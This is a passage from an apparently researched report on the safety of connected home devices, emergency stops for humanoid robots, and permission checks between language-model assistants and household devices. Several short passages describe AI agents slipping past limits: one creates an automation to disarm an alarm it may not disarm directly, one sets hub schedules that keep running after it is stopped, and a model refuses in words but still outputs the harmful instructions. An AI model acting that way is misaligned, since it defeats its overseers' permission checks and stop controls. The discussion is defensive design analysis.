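The argument is weaker when the hazard depends on the device's surroundings. ISO/IEC acknowledge that a staircase light can be dangerous if it goes out unexpectedly, and that a remotely controlled socket switches whatever is plugged into it. In these cases, they rely on the manufacturer to warn the installer or user. The towel left on a stove is a similar case.

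The guidelines also rank network messages by their potential effect on safety. An instruction such as "turn off the kitchen heater" ranks lowest, messages that change where a device gets its information rank higher, and new software ranks highest. A message of the second kind could make the left door of a double garage respond to the right door's safety sensor. The left door could then close on a child even though both sensors still work.

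TR 14762 was only advisory, and ISO/IEC replaced it with a full standard in 2009. IEC's *Home and building electronic systems (HBES) and building automation and control systems* (2021) requires that a network failure not make connected products unsafe, much as Annex U does for appliances. If people can control a potentially harmful product from outside the building, the product must have a local way to enable or disable remote control. The standard does not cover cybersecurity or systems whose main purpose is safety.

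### Heartbeats and commands that expire

Devices commonly detect a network failure with a heartbeat, a short message that one device sends to another at regular intervals. If the messages stop, the receiver treats the sender or the connection as failed and switches to its default.

The designer has to decide how many missing messages count as a failure. Suppose a hub sends a heater a heartbeat message every ten seconds, and the Wi-Fi loses 1% of messages at random. If the heater turned off after one missing message, it would turn off by mistake about 86 times a day. If it waited for three missing messages in a row, it would turn off by mistake about three times a year, but it would take around 30 seconds to detect a real failure. Real Wi-Fi often loses several messages together, so the three-message rule would probably cause more mistaken shutoffs than this.

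A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running and can reach the receiver. A hub with a faulty program can send heartbeats on time while it overheats the house, just as a faulty program can keep resetting its watchdog timer.

Another method is to make each command expire unless the sender renews it. An ordinary "on" command stays in force until an "off" command arrives, which may never happen if the network fails. A command such as "heat on for 60 seconds" ends by itself if the timer is in the heater.

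Suppose a hub with its own thermometer renews this command every 20 seconds, and the router fails after 45 seconds:

| Time | Hub and network | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hub sends "heat on for 60 seconds" | Turns on with 60 seconds left |
| 20 s | Hub renews the command | Resets its timer to 60 seconds |
| 40 s | Hub renews the command | Resets its timer to 60 seconds |
| 45 s | Router fails | Keeps heating with 55 seconds left |
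| 60 s | Hub sends a renewal, which doesn't arrive | Keeps heating with 40 seconds left |
| 70 s | Room is warm enough; hub sends "off", which doesn't arrive | Keeps heating with 30 seconds left |
| 100 s | Router is still down | Timer reaches zero and the heater turns off |
| 130 s | Router works again | Stays off |
| 131 s | The renewal from 60 s arrives late | Rejects it, because it expired at 120 s |

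With an ordinary "on" command, the heater would still have been on when the router recovered. The last row matters because networks sometimes store messages and deliver them late. If the heater counted the 60 seconds from a message's arrival, the old renewal would turn it on again. The hub therefore has to include the time it sent each command, and its clock has to agree closely with the heater's.

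With these settings, the heater turns off between 40 and 60 seconds after the network fails. A shorter limit would turn it off sooner, but brief Wi-Fi faults would interrupt the heating more often. The heater still needs a thermal cut-out in case its relay welds shut.

Expiring commands would help when someone stops an AI agent halfway through a job. If the agent itself has to renew the oven's "on" command, the oven turns off soon after the agent stops. This protection disappears if the agent creates a schedule on the hub, because the hub will keep renewing the command after the agent stops.

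### Local control, backup power and restarting

When the last command to a heating system expires, control should pass to a simple thermostat in the house, because turning the heating off by default isn't acceptable when the house is freezing. The thermostat needs only its own temperature sensor and a fixed minimum temperature. It may provide less comfort or efficiency than an AI system that uses weather forecasts and residents' habits, but it can still prevent frozen pipes.

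Backup batteries are practical for devices that sense and communicate, but much less so for devices that heat. A 72-watt-hour battery, roughly the size of a brick, can run a one-watt burglar alarm for three days. A 1,500-watt heater would drain it in less than three minutes. Even with a battery, the alarm can't send a message through a router that has lost power, so the router needs a battery too, or the alarm needs a mobile connection.

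Some devices, such as a motorised valve that has to close, need only enough stored energy to reach their safe state. The IEC lists such a reserve as one way to meet its requirement that products restart safely after a power cut. A product can also return to its previous state, go to a fixed state, or determine a safe state using information from other devices.

Returning to the previous state after a power cut suits a refrigerator, but it can be dangerous for a heater. Someone might hang wet clothes over a heater during the cut, forget it had been on, and go out before the power returns. A heater should stay off until a person turns it on again. Expiring commands help here too, because any command sent before a long power cut will have expired. But the hub may restart and send a new command from its schedule, so the heater still needs its own restart rule.

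### The Nest thermostat fault of January 2016

In December 2015, Nest sent its thermostats a software update with a fault that took about two weeks to appear. In January, some of the thermostats stopped controlling the heating. According to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016), the update could keep the battery from charging properly, which made the thermostat shut down.

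NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a syndicated New York Times column by Nick Bilton, reports that Bilton had set his thermostat to 70°F (21°C) overnight. When a crying baby woke the parents at 4 a.m., they found the thermostat off and the baby's room at 64°F (18°C). Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold* quotes another owner whose two thermostats both failed, leaving the house at 60°F (16°C) with no way to turn up the heat manually.

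Nest sent out a software fix, but some owners had to restart their thermostats by hand. This could take nine steps, including taking the thermostat off the wall, charging it from a USB cable for 15 minutes, putting it back and charging it for at least another hour. An owner who was away could not do this, and frozen pipes were likely to go unnoticed longest in an empty house.

Nest told Bilton that it had solved the problem for 99.5% of its customers. It didn't say how many had lost their heating. The remaining 0.5% would be 5,000 of every million customers.

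When an update disabled the Nest thermostat's battery, the heating stayed off even though the mains supply and the internet were working. A backup for either would not have helped. Nest's current safety temperature feature runs on the thermostat, so it also fails if the thermostat has no power. A separate mechanical frost thermostat would be better protection because it can turn on the heating when the house gets too cold, even if the main thermostat's software or battery has failed.

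The delay also makes it less useful to test an update on a small group of homes first. If Nest had tried this update in 1,000 homes for a week, it would probably have found nothing wrong. Manufacturers need longer trials, or thermostats that return to their previous software when the battery starts to run down.

### The Eight Sleep beds of October 2025

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools each side of a bed. Some customers also have a motorised base that raises the head or legs. A feature called Autopilot uses AI software in the cloud to adjust the temperature and position during the night.

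At about 3:11 a.m. Eastern Time on October 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, reported errors at its US-EAST-1 group of data centres. Amazon traced the problem to the system that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use (Chan, 2025, *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*). Users of Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers complained that their devices had stopped working.

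During an AWS outage, Eight Sleep's smart beds stayed at their previous settings and customers could not control them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some beds kept heating and others stayed upright. One woman had to unplug hers. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025) says the beds were working again by 6 p.m.

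These accounts rely mostly on customers' complaints and don't establish how hot the beds became. Some beds may have just held a warm setting that Autopilot would normally have lowered later in the night. Eight Sleep's *The Pod 6 Hub* gives a temperature range of 55 to 110°F (13 to 43°C) for a newer model, and several hours near the top of that range could still harm someone who can't feel heat or move away.

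Holding the last setting is sensible during a brief fault, but not when a heated bed has lost its controller for hours. Unplugging the bed stops the heat but doesn't lower a raised base. Similarly, cutting power to a robot that needs it to stand doesn't lower the robot safely to the floor.

Within days, Eight Sleep began releasing a backup mode. According to its *Making the Pod outage-proof*, the phone app now connects to the Pod by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link that doesn't use the internet. During an outage, customers can turn the Pod off, change its temperature, lower the base and stop an alarm. Autopilot and the bedtime schedule don't run, and customers can't set new alarms. The first release covered cloud outages on Pods 3, 4 and 5, with support for Wi-Fi failures to follow.

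Eight Sleep says manual control of the Pod works without the cloud, but the backup mode starts automatically only after five minutes without Wi-Fi. In a cloud outage, the company's staff have to turn it on for the affected beds. Eight Sleep doesn't explain how their command reaches a bed that has lost contact with the cloud, so the backup may depend on some of the company's online systems still working. If the service that controls the Pod sent it a regular signal, the Pod could detect a cloud failure when the signal stopped and switch to backup mode by itself.

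The backup mode also requires someone to wake up and find a phone. Eight Sleep doesn't mention a time limit on heating during an outage. If temperature commands expired after, say, 30 minutes, the bed could return to a mild temperature while its owner slept.

### When the company ends the service

Five days after the AWS outage, Google permanently disconnected its first- and second-generation Nest thermostats from its apps. According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, owners could still control the heating at the thermostat. But the disconnection ended a safety function called Emergency Shutoff.

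Emergency Shutoff connected the thermostat to a Nest Protect alarm. If the alarm detected carbon monoxide, the thermostat turned off gas or oil heating, a common source of the gas. Google's *Learn about Emergency Shutoff* says that the heating does not restart automatically afterwards. Setting the home to "Away" disables the function, so that a false alarm can't leave an empty house to freeze. This is reasonable because carbon monoxide mainly endangers people who are at home.

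Owners of the older thermostats no longer have this automatic cut-off. If their furnace produces carbon monoxide at night, the alarm can still sound, but someone has to wake up and turn off the heating.

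## Emergency stop buttons, and robots that fall without power

Without an automatic cut-off, a person has to stop the danger by hand. For a machine with moving parts, this often means pressing a red button. Most machines can then have their power cut, but a robot that balances on two legs would fall over.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

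| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Possible household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once, then coasts or brakes to rest | Off | A food processor that goes dead when someone lifts the lid |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then loses power | Off | A washing machine that brakes its drum before the motor switches off |
| 2 | Slows down under control | On | A robot arm that pauses and holds a pan level |

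A category 0 stop only needs a switch to open, but the machine may then coast for a while. Suppose a saw blade takes eight seconds to coast to a stop, or one second if the motor brakes it. A category 1 stop is then much quicker, if the motor and its controller still work. The designer can add a timer that cuts the power after two seconds whether or not the blade has stopped.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving again. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, accepts only categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off.

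An escalator may need two kinds of stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people and institutions halt machines and AI systems, describes the "glide stop" that Washington's transit authority used for routine halts, which brought the steps to a gentle stop within 60 inches (1.5 metres). An emergency stop acts immediately, and pressing the button needlessly can injure riders.

### Limits on what an emergency stop may do

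An emergency stop overrides every other command and holds until someone resets it, but ISO does not allow it to interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. The machine must also stop "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention".

Some components may therefore need to keep their power. ISO mentions brakes and magnetic chucks. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal while a machine works on it, and the metal can come loose if the chuck loses power. Similarly, a household robot whose grip depends on its motors could drop a pot of boiling water if its power is cut.

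Gravity was a problem for emergency stops long before humanoid robots. Leuze, a German maker of industrial sensors, warns that a vertical machine part without a brake can drop even after its compressed air has been safely shut off. A spring-loaded brake that clamps when the power fails solves this for a lift or a robot arm on a fixed base.

ISO also notes that an emergency stop doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start. Someone freeing a sock from a robot's wheel should disconnect the power first, even if the robot has already stopped.

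ISO's rule that a single action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop is hard to meet with a phone app, which needs an unlocked phone, an account and a working connection. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. The child could press a physical button. But a button on the back of a moving robot is useful only to someone willing to approach it. A wireless remote works from a distance, but it may be misplaced or have a flat battery.

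### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

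Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Perez says two people briefly pulled at McCluskey but then moved on.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the button was faulty, but they don't establish why nobody used it. The riders may not have noticed it, realised that McCluskey was choking, or known that they were allowed to press it. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, later said that anyone can press the red button in an emergency, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

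The Davis case may be unusual. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But some people at Davis tried to help and still didn't use the control that could have stopped the machine.

The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In July 2026, the same escalator trapped a second person's clothing, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) says the rider just ahead pressed the button, and the victim had a hand injury. One better outcome doesn't show that the campaign worked, especially since a helper was so close. Still, City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) sensibly advises riders to find the button beforehand.

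If the button is obvious, people will also press it without a reason. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranks that would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In London, people can be fined for stopping an escalator when there is no emergency. Fines won't deter a toddler at home, so a home robot has to stop safely even when nothing is wrong, perhaps while it is carrying soup.

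If someone pressed an emergency stop in time in nine out of ten emergencies, it would fail in one out of ten, however good its electronics. The failure rate could be higher at home, because the only person in the room may be trapped under the robot and unable to reach the button.

### How far away a person has to be

Factories therefore rely first on sensors that stop the machine automatically. A common one is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. It must be far enough from the machine that a person who walks through it can't reach the moving parts before they stop.

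ISO 13855 gives the formula for this distance. ISO (2024) published the current edition in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains it:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

- S is the minimum distance, never less than 100 mm.
- K is the person's speed: 1,600 mm per second for walking, or 2,000 for a reaching arm.
- T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe.
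- D (written D_DS in the standard) allows for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before it reacts.
- Z covers uncertainties such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

Suppose a robot arm on a fixed base stands behind a light curtain. The sensor and controller take 0.05 seconds, the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, and the designer adds 0.05 seconds as a margin, so T is 0.4. With 150 mm for D and 60 mm for Z, the distance is:

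S = (1,600 × 0.4) + 150 + 60 = 850 mm

If designers measure T on a real machine, they take the slowest of ten measurements.

A walking robot can also move towards the person while it is stopping. When nobody knows which direction the person will come from, the 2024 edition adds another distance:

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_c²

Here v₀ is the robot's starting speed, d is how quickly it slows down, and t_m is how long the slowing takes. The last term accounts for any acceleration a during the time t_c before the safety controller responds.

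Take a robot that walks at a steady 500 mm per second, carries on for 0.12 seconds after detection, and then slows evenly to a halt over one second. T is 1.12 seconds, and the last term is zero:

S_M = (500 × 1.12) − (500/2 × 1²) = 310 mm

With the same allowances as before, the total distance is (1,600 × 1.12) + 150 + 60 + 310, or about 2.3 metres. That is nearly three times the distance for the fixed arm, mostly because the robot takes longer to stop. The added term assumes that the robot slows at a constant rate, which is doubtful if it has to finish its step.

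Few kitchens have 2.3 metres to spare around a robot, and a home may need more, because the ISO standard covers only people aged 14 and over and excludes approaches by running, jumping or falling. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.4 metres before this robot stopped. A household robot therefore can't rely mainly on distance. It has to slow down near people, and any collision has to be too mild to injure them.

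The standard also leaves out gravity falls, so its formula doesn't keep anyone clear of a robot that topples.

### Why a legged robot falls when it loses power

A two-legged robot collapses if its motors lose power. A chair stays upright because its weight is above the area between its legs, but the area under and between a robot's two feet is small. While the robot walks, its weight is often outside that area, and it stays up only because the next foot lands in time. Motors in the hips, knees and ankles make constant corrections to keep it balanced, and without power those joints go slack.

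Locking the joints with brakes doesn't necessarily prevent a fall. A robot that freezes in mid-step is stiff and leaning over one foot, so it topples like a pole. When a uniform pole of length L tips about its base, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1.7-metre pole, this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

A heavier pole would land at the same speed but with more energy. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor, a 30 kg robot releases about 250 joules when it falls, and a 65 kg robot about 540. A robot with slack knees would probably crumple rather than topple, so its head would land closer to where it stood and at a lower speed.

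People tend to press an emergency stop when somebody is close to the machine, so a robot that falls when stopped is likely to fall while a person is within reach.

### A safety system around a Unitree G1

Ding and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, tried to apply ordinary machine-safety methods to this problem. They used a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot walked between two stations along a conveyor and moved a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

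If a person crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends it a wireless stop message. The messages carry sequence numbers and checksums so that the receiver can detect lost or damaged ones. When the message arrives, a program on the robot's own computer signals the walking software to halt. The robot then stands still, with its motors on, until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the restart.

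If the wireless link fails, a timer on the robot runs out and triggers the same halt. A heater can switch itself off when its heartbeat signal stops, but the robot has to keep balancing.

Established standards let engineers assess the sensors, the button and the external controller. Ding and colleagues could not certify the last part of the chain, in which the robot receives the message and comes to a balanced stop. In Siemens' reference design for an ordinary machine, two contactors do this job by cutting the power, and engineers can calculate their failure rates. The G1 has nothing equivalent, for several reasons:

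- Its computer is ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating.
- Its balancing software is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or how many of its faults it detects.
- No standard for humanoids sets out what the balancing software would have to prove.

Unlike a machine that stays still without power, the G1 must keep balancing after it stops, so a software fault, a lost sensor signal or a strong push can still make it fall.

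The robot can slow quickly when both feet are on the floor. If one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down first, and it may fall if it brakes too sharply. The designers therefore have to base the safety distance on the slowest case, a stop in mid-step.

| Stage of the stop | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 10 ms |
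| Safety controller decides | 40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 39 ms measured, 192 ms allowed |
| Robot's computer receives it | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the total using the measured wireless delay. But a message could take up to 192 milliseconds before the timer treats the link as dead, so that limit seems a better figure for the worst case. It raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds, and the extra time is enough for a walking person to cover another 24 centimetres. With either figure, the part of the chain that nobody can certify accounts for at least 80% of the total time.

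The engineers then cut the communication three times in each of four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the controller. The robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials can't establish much. A robot that fell in 22% of its stops would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 12. The trials also tested only whether working software responds to a lost signal, not what happens when the balancing software itself fails. Measurements of the stopping distance at different speeds are still to come.

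The robot's standing halt doesn't fit the stop categories well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but say they would first have to verify whether and when the robot's power goes off. If the motors stay on to keep the robot standing, the halt looks more like category 2, which ISO 13850 doesn't accept for an emergency stop.

A one-second delay can also make people think the stop has failed. Perez describes an incident at Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them. A robot that needs a second to finish its step should confirm at once, with a light or a sound, that the stop has begun, because otherwise someone may grab it.

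### Learning whether a robot can still stop

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this for a G1 while it works. For each state x, meaning the robot's current position and movement, they define:

V(x) = the probability that a stop started in state x succeeds

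A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a fixed standing pose within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything or bending a joint too far. In the pose, both feet are on the ground and the arms are raised beside the body. The robot counts as stoppable if the network's estimate of V(x) is at least as high as a threshold the designer chooses.

Finding out whether a stop would succeed requires trying it, and a failed trial can break a real robot, so Sun and colleagues ran their trials in a simulator. They recorded a robot taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it to another area and putting it down. They then loaded individual moments from these recordings into the simulator, triggered a stop from each one, and labelled the moment safe or unsafe according to the result.

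Most moments are easy to judge, so labelling them all wastes computing time. The researchers began with three runs of the task and checked which moments the network misjudged. They then added three new runs at a time and took more samples from the kinds of moments that had caused errors. The table compares simulation results for this targeted method and for sampling at even intervals.

| Sampling | Runs of the task | Labelled moments | Safe moments judged correctly | Unsafe moments judged correctly |
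|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Targeted sampling did almost as well as even sampling of the same 54 runs, with 42% fewer simulated stops. Its advantage over the 30-run version is harder to interpret because targeted sampling also used a greater variety of runs.

The simulations also showed that an emergency stop would have been unsafe at about 28% of moments, sampled at even intervals. In most of these cases, the robot stayed standing with its legs still, but its upper body hit something, because the stopping program moves the arms into their final pose without taking account of nearby objects. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A stopping program that kept the arms clear of the conveyor might prevent many of these collisions without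 any need for prediction.

The network performed well under simulated changes to the robot's joints and motors, but poorly on grippier floors, where the robot could trip over its own feet as it braked. On those floors it detected only 74.7% of unsafe moments, compared with 88.8% under normal conditions. In a home, grip may change within a few metres, from tiles to carpet to a rubber bath mat.

On five new runs by the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of unsafe moments but only 70% of safe ones. The method gets its labels by replaying recorded moments in the simulator, so this test seems to measure agreement with simulated stops rather than with stops the real robot carried out.

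### Why a good prediction is not a guarantee

The researchers could make the network more or less cautious by changing the threshold. They tried this in simulation, on equal numbers of safe and unsafe moments.

| Setting | Unsafe moments missed | Safe moments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 0.6% | 38% |
| Cautious | 3.5% | 12% |
| Balanced | 6% | 6% |
| Lenient | 18% | 1% |

This is the same trade-off as with a smoke alarm. If the robot stopped at every warning, the very cautious setting would interrupt it in more than a third of its safe moments.

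Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% on unsafe moments meets the requirements of SIL 2. A miss rate of 0.6% is within SIL 2's range for safety functions that rarely have to act, but a robot at work may enter unsafe states many times an hour. Its safety function would therefore have to meet SIL 2's hourly limit of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

The misses are also systematic, so the network would probably misjudge the same position beside the dishwasher every day. Its score on test data from one task doesn't measure the rest of the safety system, such as the stopping program and the motors.

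In a later study, Ding and colleagues describe the network's output as a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee. The two studies differ on this point although three Siemens engineers worked on both. The later, more cautious view is better supported.

The network doesn't yet trigger stops by itself, which Sun and colleagues leave to future work. It would probably be most useful before an emergency, for example by making the robot slow down or take a different path when the network's estimate drops. If someone presses the button at an unsafe moment, the network can't work out how to stop the robot safely, even if its warning is accurate. For that, Sun and colleagues suggest a second program that first moves the robot to a position from which it can stop safely.

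### Designs that make a stop less dangerous

A manufacturer can also change the robot so that less depends on perfect balance.

Low weight reduces the energy of a fall, and padding spreads the impact over a longer distance. If a body absorbed all 250 joules of the 30 kg robot's fall over one centimetre, the average force would be 25,000 newtons. Over five centimetres of padding, it would be 5,000 newtons, still about the weight of 500 kg. In a real fall, the floor and several parts of the robot would share the energy, but these figures suggest that a light, soft humanoid could still badly hurt a small child.

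NEO, a humanoid that the company 1X sells for use in homes, follows this approach. At its launch in October 2025, 1X said it weighed 66 pounds (30 kg) and had a soft outer body and joints driven by tendons. 1X also said NEO could lift more than 150 pounds (68 kg). If the company's claims are accurate, NEO is light for its height but strong enough to crush a hand, so its controller still has to limit its force.

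Alternatively, the robot could kneel or sit before it loses power. If its centre of mass drops from 0.85 to 0.4 metres, a 30 kg robot can release about 120 joules in a fall instead of 250, and it may not fall at all. This would be a true category 1 stop. However, kneeling takes time and clear floor space, and it depends on the same balancing software that may have caused the emergency. The robot could also trap a person or a pet underneath it.

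A robot with a wide, wheeled base can stand without power, and spring-loaded brakes can hold its wheels and keep its arms from dropping. It can still tip if it carries too much too far out. For example, a 40 kg robot whose weight is centred 25 centimetres behind the front edge of its base can hold 10 kg at 55 centimetres beyond that edge, since 10 × 55 is less than 40 × 25. With 20 kg at the same distance, it falls forward. A wheeled base also can't climb ordinary stairs, and a robot that balances on two wheels needs power to stay upright, just as a walking one does.

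A separate safety controller can enforce a speed limit, receive the stop command and cut the power once the robot is down, even if the main computer has failed. It can't keep the robot upright unless it also runs balancing software, which would need the same evidence that Ding and colleagues found missing. A separate checker can also supervise a language model that gives the robot its tasks.

Agility Robotics announced in March 2025 that its humanoid Digit, which moves containers in warehouses and factories, had gained a category 1 stop and a safety controller. This too is a company claim, and it doesn't show how reliably Digit stays upright while it stops. But a warehouse can train its staff, keep people out of the robot's area and leave empty floor around it, so if Digit falls, it will probably hit the concrete and not a person. In a home, NEO has to work beside children, pets and visitors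 who have never seen a robot's stop button.

For a home without stairs, a stable wheeled base looks like the safest of these designs, because it keeps the robot upright even when the software fails. A home that needs a legged robot would have to combine the other measures: a light, padded body, low speed, and a controlled descent before the power goes off.

### Standards for household and balancing robots

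The main international standard for robots that help people at home is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that physically help a person move, and robots that carry people. ISO has since worked on a revision that extends it to service robots more generally. UL 3300, from the safety organisation UL, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots for consumers and businesses. A household humanoid could fall under either standard, but neither was written mainly for machines that must keep balancing after an emergency stop.

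ISO 25785-1, still a draft in 2025, addresses that problem for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they use legs or wheels. Ding and colleagues reported in 2026 that no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids yet existed. They added that the current standards for industrial and collaborative robots, including the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, are based on the assumption that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power.

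Even if finished, ISO 25785-1 would apply to a robot like Digit in a warehouse and not to NEO in a living room. It could still give makers of household robots a method for testing a balanced stop, but they would have to add tests for children, stairs, rugs and people asleep on the floor.

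## Safeguards between a language model and household devices

A robot that can stop without falling can still carry out a dangerous command. When a language model chooses the commands, household safety depends on checks between the model and the devices, and on limits built into the devices.

### What happens to a spoken request

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a robot run by a language model into planning, translation, execution and feedback. A home assistant goes through similar steps, with a permission check before the command is sent.

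Google (2026) suggests phrases such as "make the living room a little warmer" for Gemini for Home, the language-model assistant on its smart speakers.

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The model identifies a request for slightly more heat in the living room | It mistakes "living room" for "dining room" |
| Choice of command | It raises the living-room thermostat from 20°C to 21°C | It turns on a portable heater with a similar name |
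| Permission check | Software confirms that the speaker may control this thermostat | A visiting child has the same rights as the owner |
| Execution | The thermostat receives the command and starts the heating | The message gets lost |
| Confirmation | The assistant reports what happened | It reports success although the boiler never lit |

Small changes in wording can matter at the first two steps. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the same ball. One remedy is for the model to ask what the user means, as Gemini has been able to do since November 2026 when several devices match a command, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026). This won't help if the model has misheard the room and only one device there matches.

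The last step requires evidence from the house that the command worked. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physical task is complete when it has had the intended effect, and a plausible description of the effect isn't enough. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, people can ask Google's app which lights are on. But a device's own report may only repeat the last command it received, so a separate measurement is better. For example, if a heater's socket still supplies 1,500 watts after an "off" command, the heater is on, even if its app shows it as off.

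### What Gemini and Alexa can operate

The Gemini phone app can control lights, sockets, thermostats, heaters, fans, blinds, televisions, washing machines, coffee makers and vacuum cleaners, according to Google. It can't unlock a door or complete any security action that requires a PIN. For these, it sends the user to the Google Home app.

The older Google Assistant was more permissive. It let people unlock a door by voice if they also gave a PIN, according to Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*. The lock maker Nuki says that the switch to Gemini ended both unlocking and locking by voice because of a limitation in how Gemini handles PINs. In the forum answer *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, however, the Google community specialist moralesvicente describes the block as a deliberate protection that also covers garage doors. If so, it is broader than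 necessary, since locking a door usually makes a house more secure. A home that has moved its speakers to Gemini can't return to Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

Amazon's Alexa can unlock some doors by voice. According to Consumer Reports, the feature was off by default when Amazon introduced it, and owners had to re-enter their account password and create a PIN to enable it. Instructions from the lock maker Solity (2026) still require a four-digit PIN. Three random guesses at such a PIN have a 0.03% chance of success, but a visitor who overhears the owner say it can unlock the door on the first attempt.

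On some earbuds and smart glasses, users of the older Alexa can block responses about smart home devices while their phone is locked. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* says this setting isn't available with Alexa+, the company's newer language-model assistant.

Google has also opened its system to other companies' AI agents. In September 2026, it announced Home MCP, which connects them to household devices through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI systems and outside tools. Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home* that Claude and OpenClaw are among the agents that can use it. Door locks remain off limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*.

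By November, agents with early access could also create and change household automations, Keverenge reports. Google's automations had been able to arm and disarm security systems since May, according to Android Central's *Google Home rolls out a hassle-free automation update*. If Google checked only an agent's direct commands, an agent that wasn't allowed to disarm the burglar alarm could create an automation to do it later. The permission check therefore has to cover an automation's actions, and ideally happen again when the automation runs.

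These restrictions seem designed more to prevent burglary than fire. Gemini won't unlock the front door, but it can turn on a heater, or a socket with a heater plugged into it. Google addresses this risk mainly with a warning. On its help page, it describes home controls as "for convenience only" and tells people not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop a device could hurt someone. But anyone who says "turn off the heater" on the way out of the house is relying on Gemini in this way. Google attaches a similar warning to automations.

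### Limits on commands, values and rates

A manufacturer can limit the model to a short list of commands for each device. An oven might accept "off" and "report temperature" but have no command for turning it on, so an error by the model can't start it. A general-purpose socket weakens this protection because "on" may start a lamp one day and a heater the next.

Software has to check the command itself, because the model's reply can be misleading. Huang and colleagues describe a failure in which a model refuses a harmful request in words but still produces the instructions to carry it out.

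Value limits restrict the numbers in a command. A hub might accept thermostat settings only between 16°C and 23°C. Limiting only the size of each change isn't enough, since ten one-degree requests for "a little warmer" would raise the setting from 20°C to 30°C.

Rate limits restrict how often a device may change state, so that an AI controller can't quickly wear out a relay. A relay that lasts 100,000 operations could wear out in 69 days at one operation a minute, but would last nearly two years if the hub allowed only one every ten minutes.

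Some commands are dangerous only in combination. Turning off a kitchen's extractor fan and lighting a gas hob are each normally harmless, but doing both could let carbon monoxide build up. Gemini can now carry out several actions from one sentence, which makes such combinations more likely. A manufacturer could write rules for the worst of the 190 possible pairs in a home with 20 devices, but probably not for every larger combination.

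### A bath at 60°C

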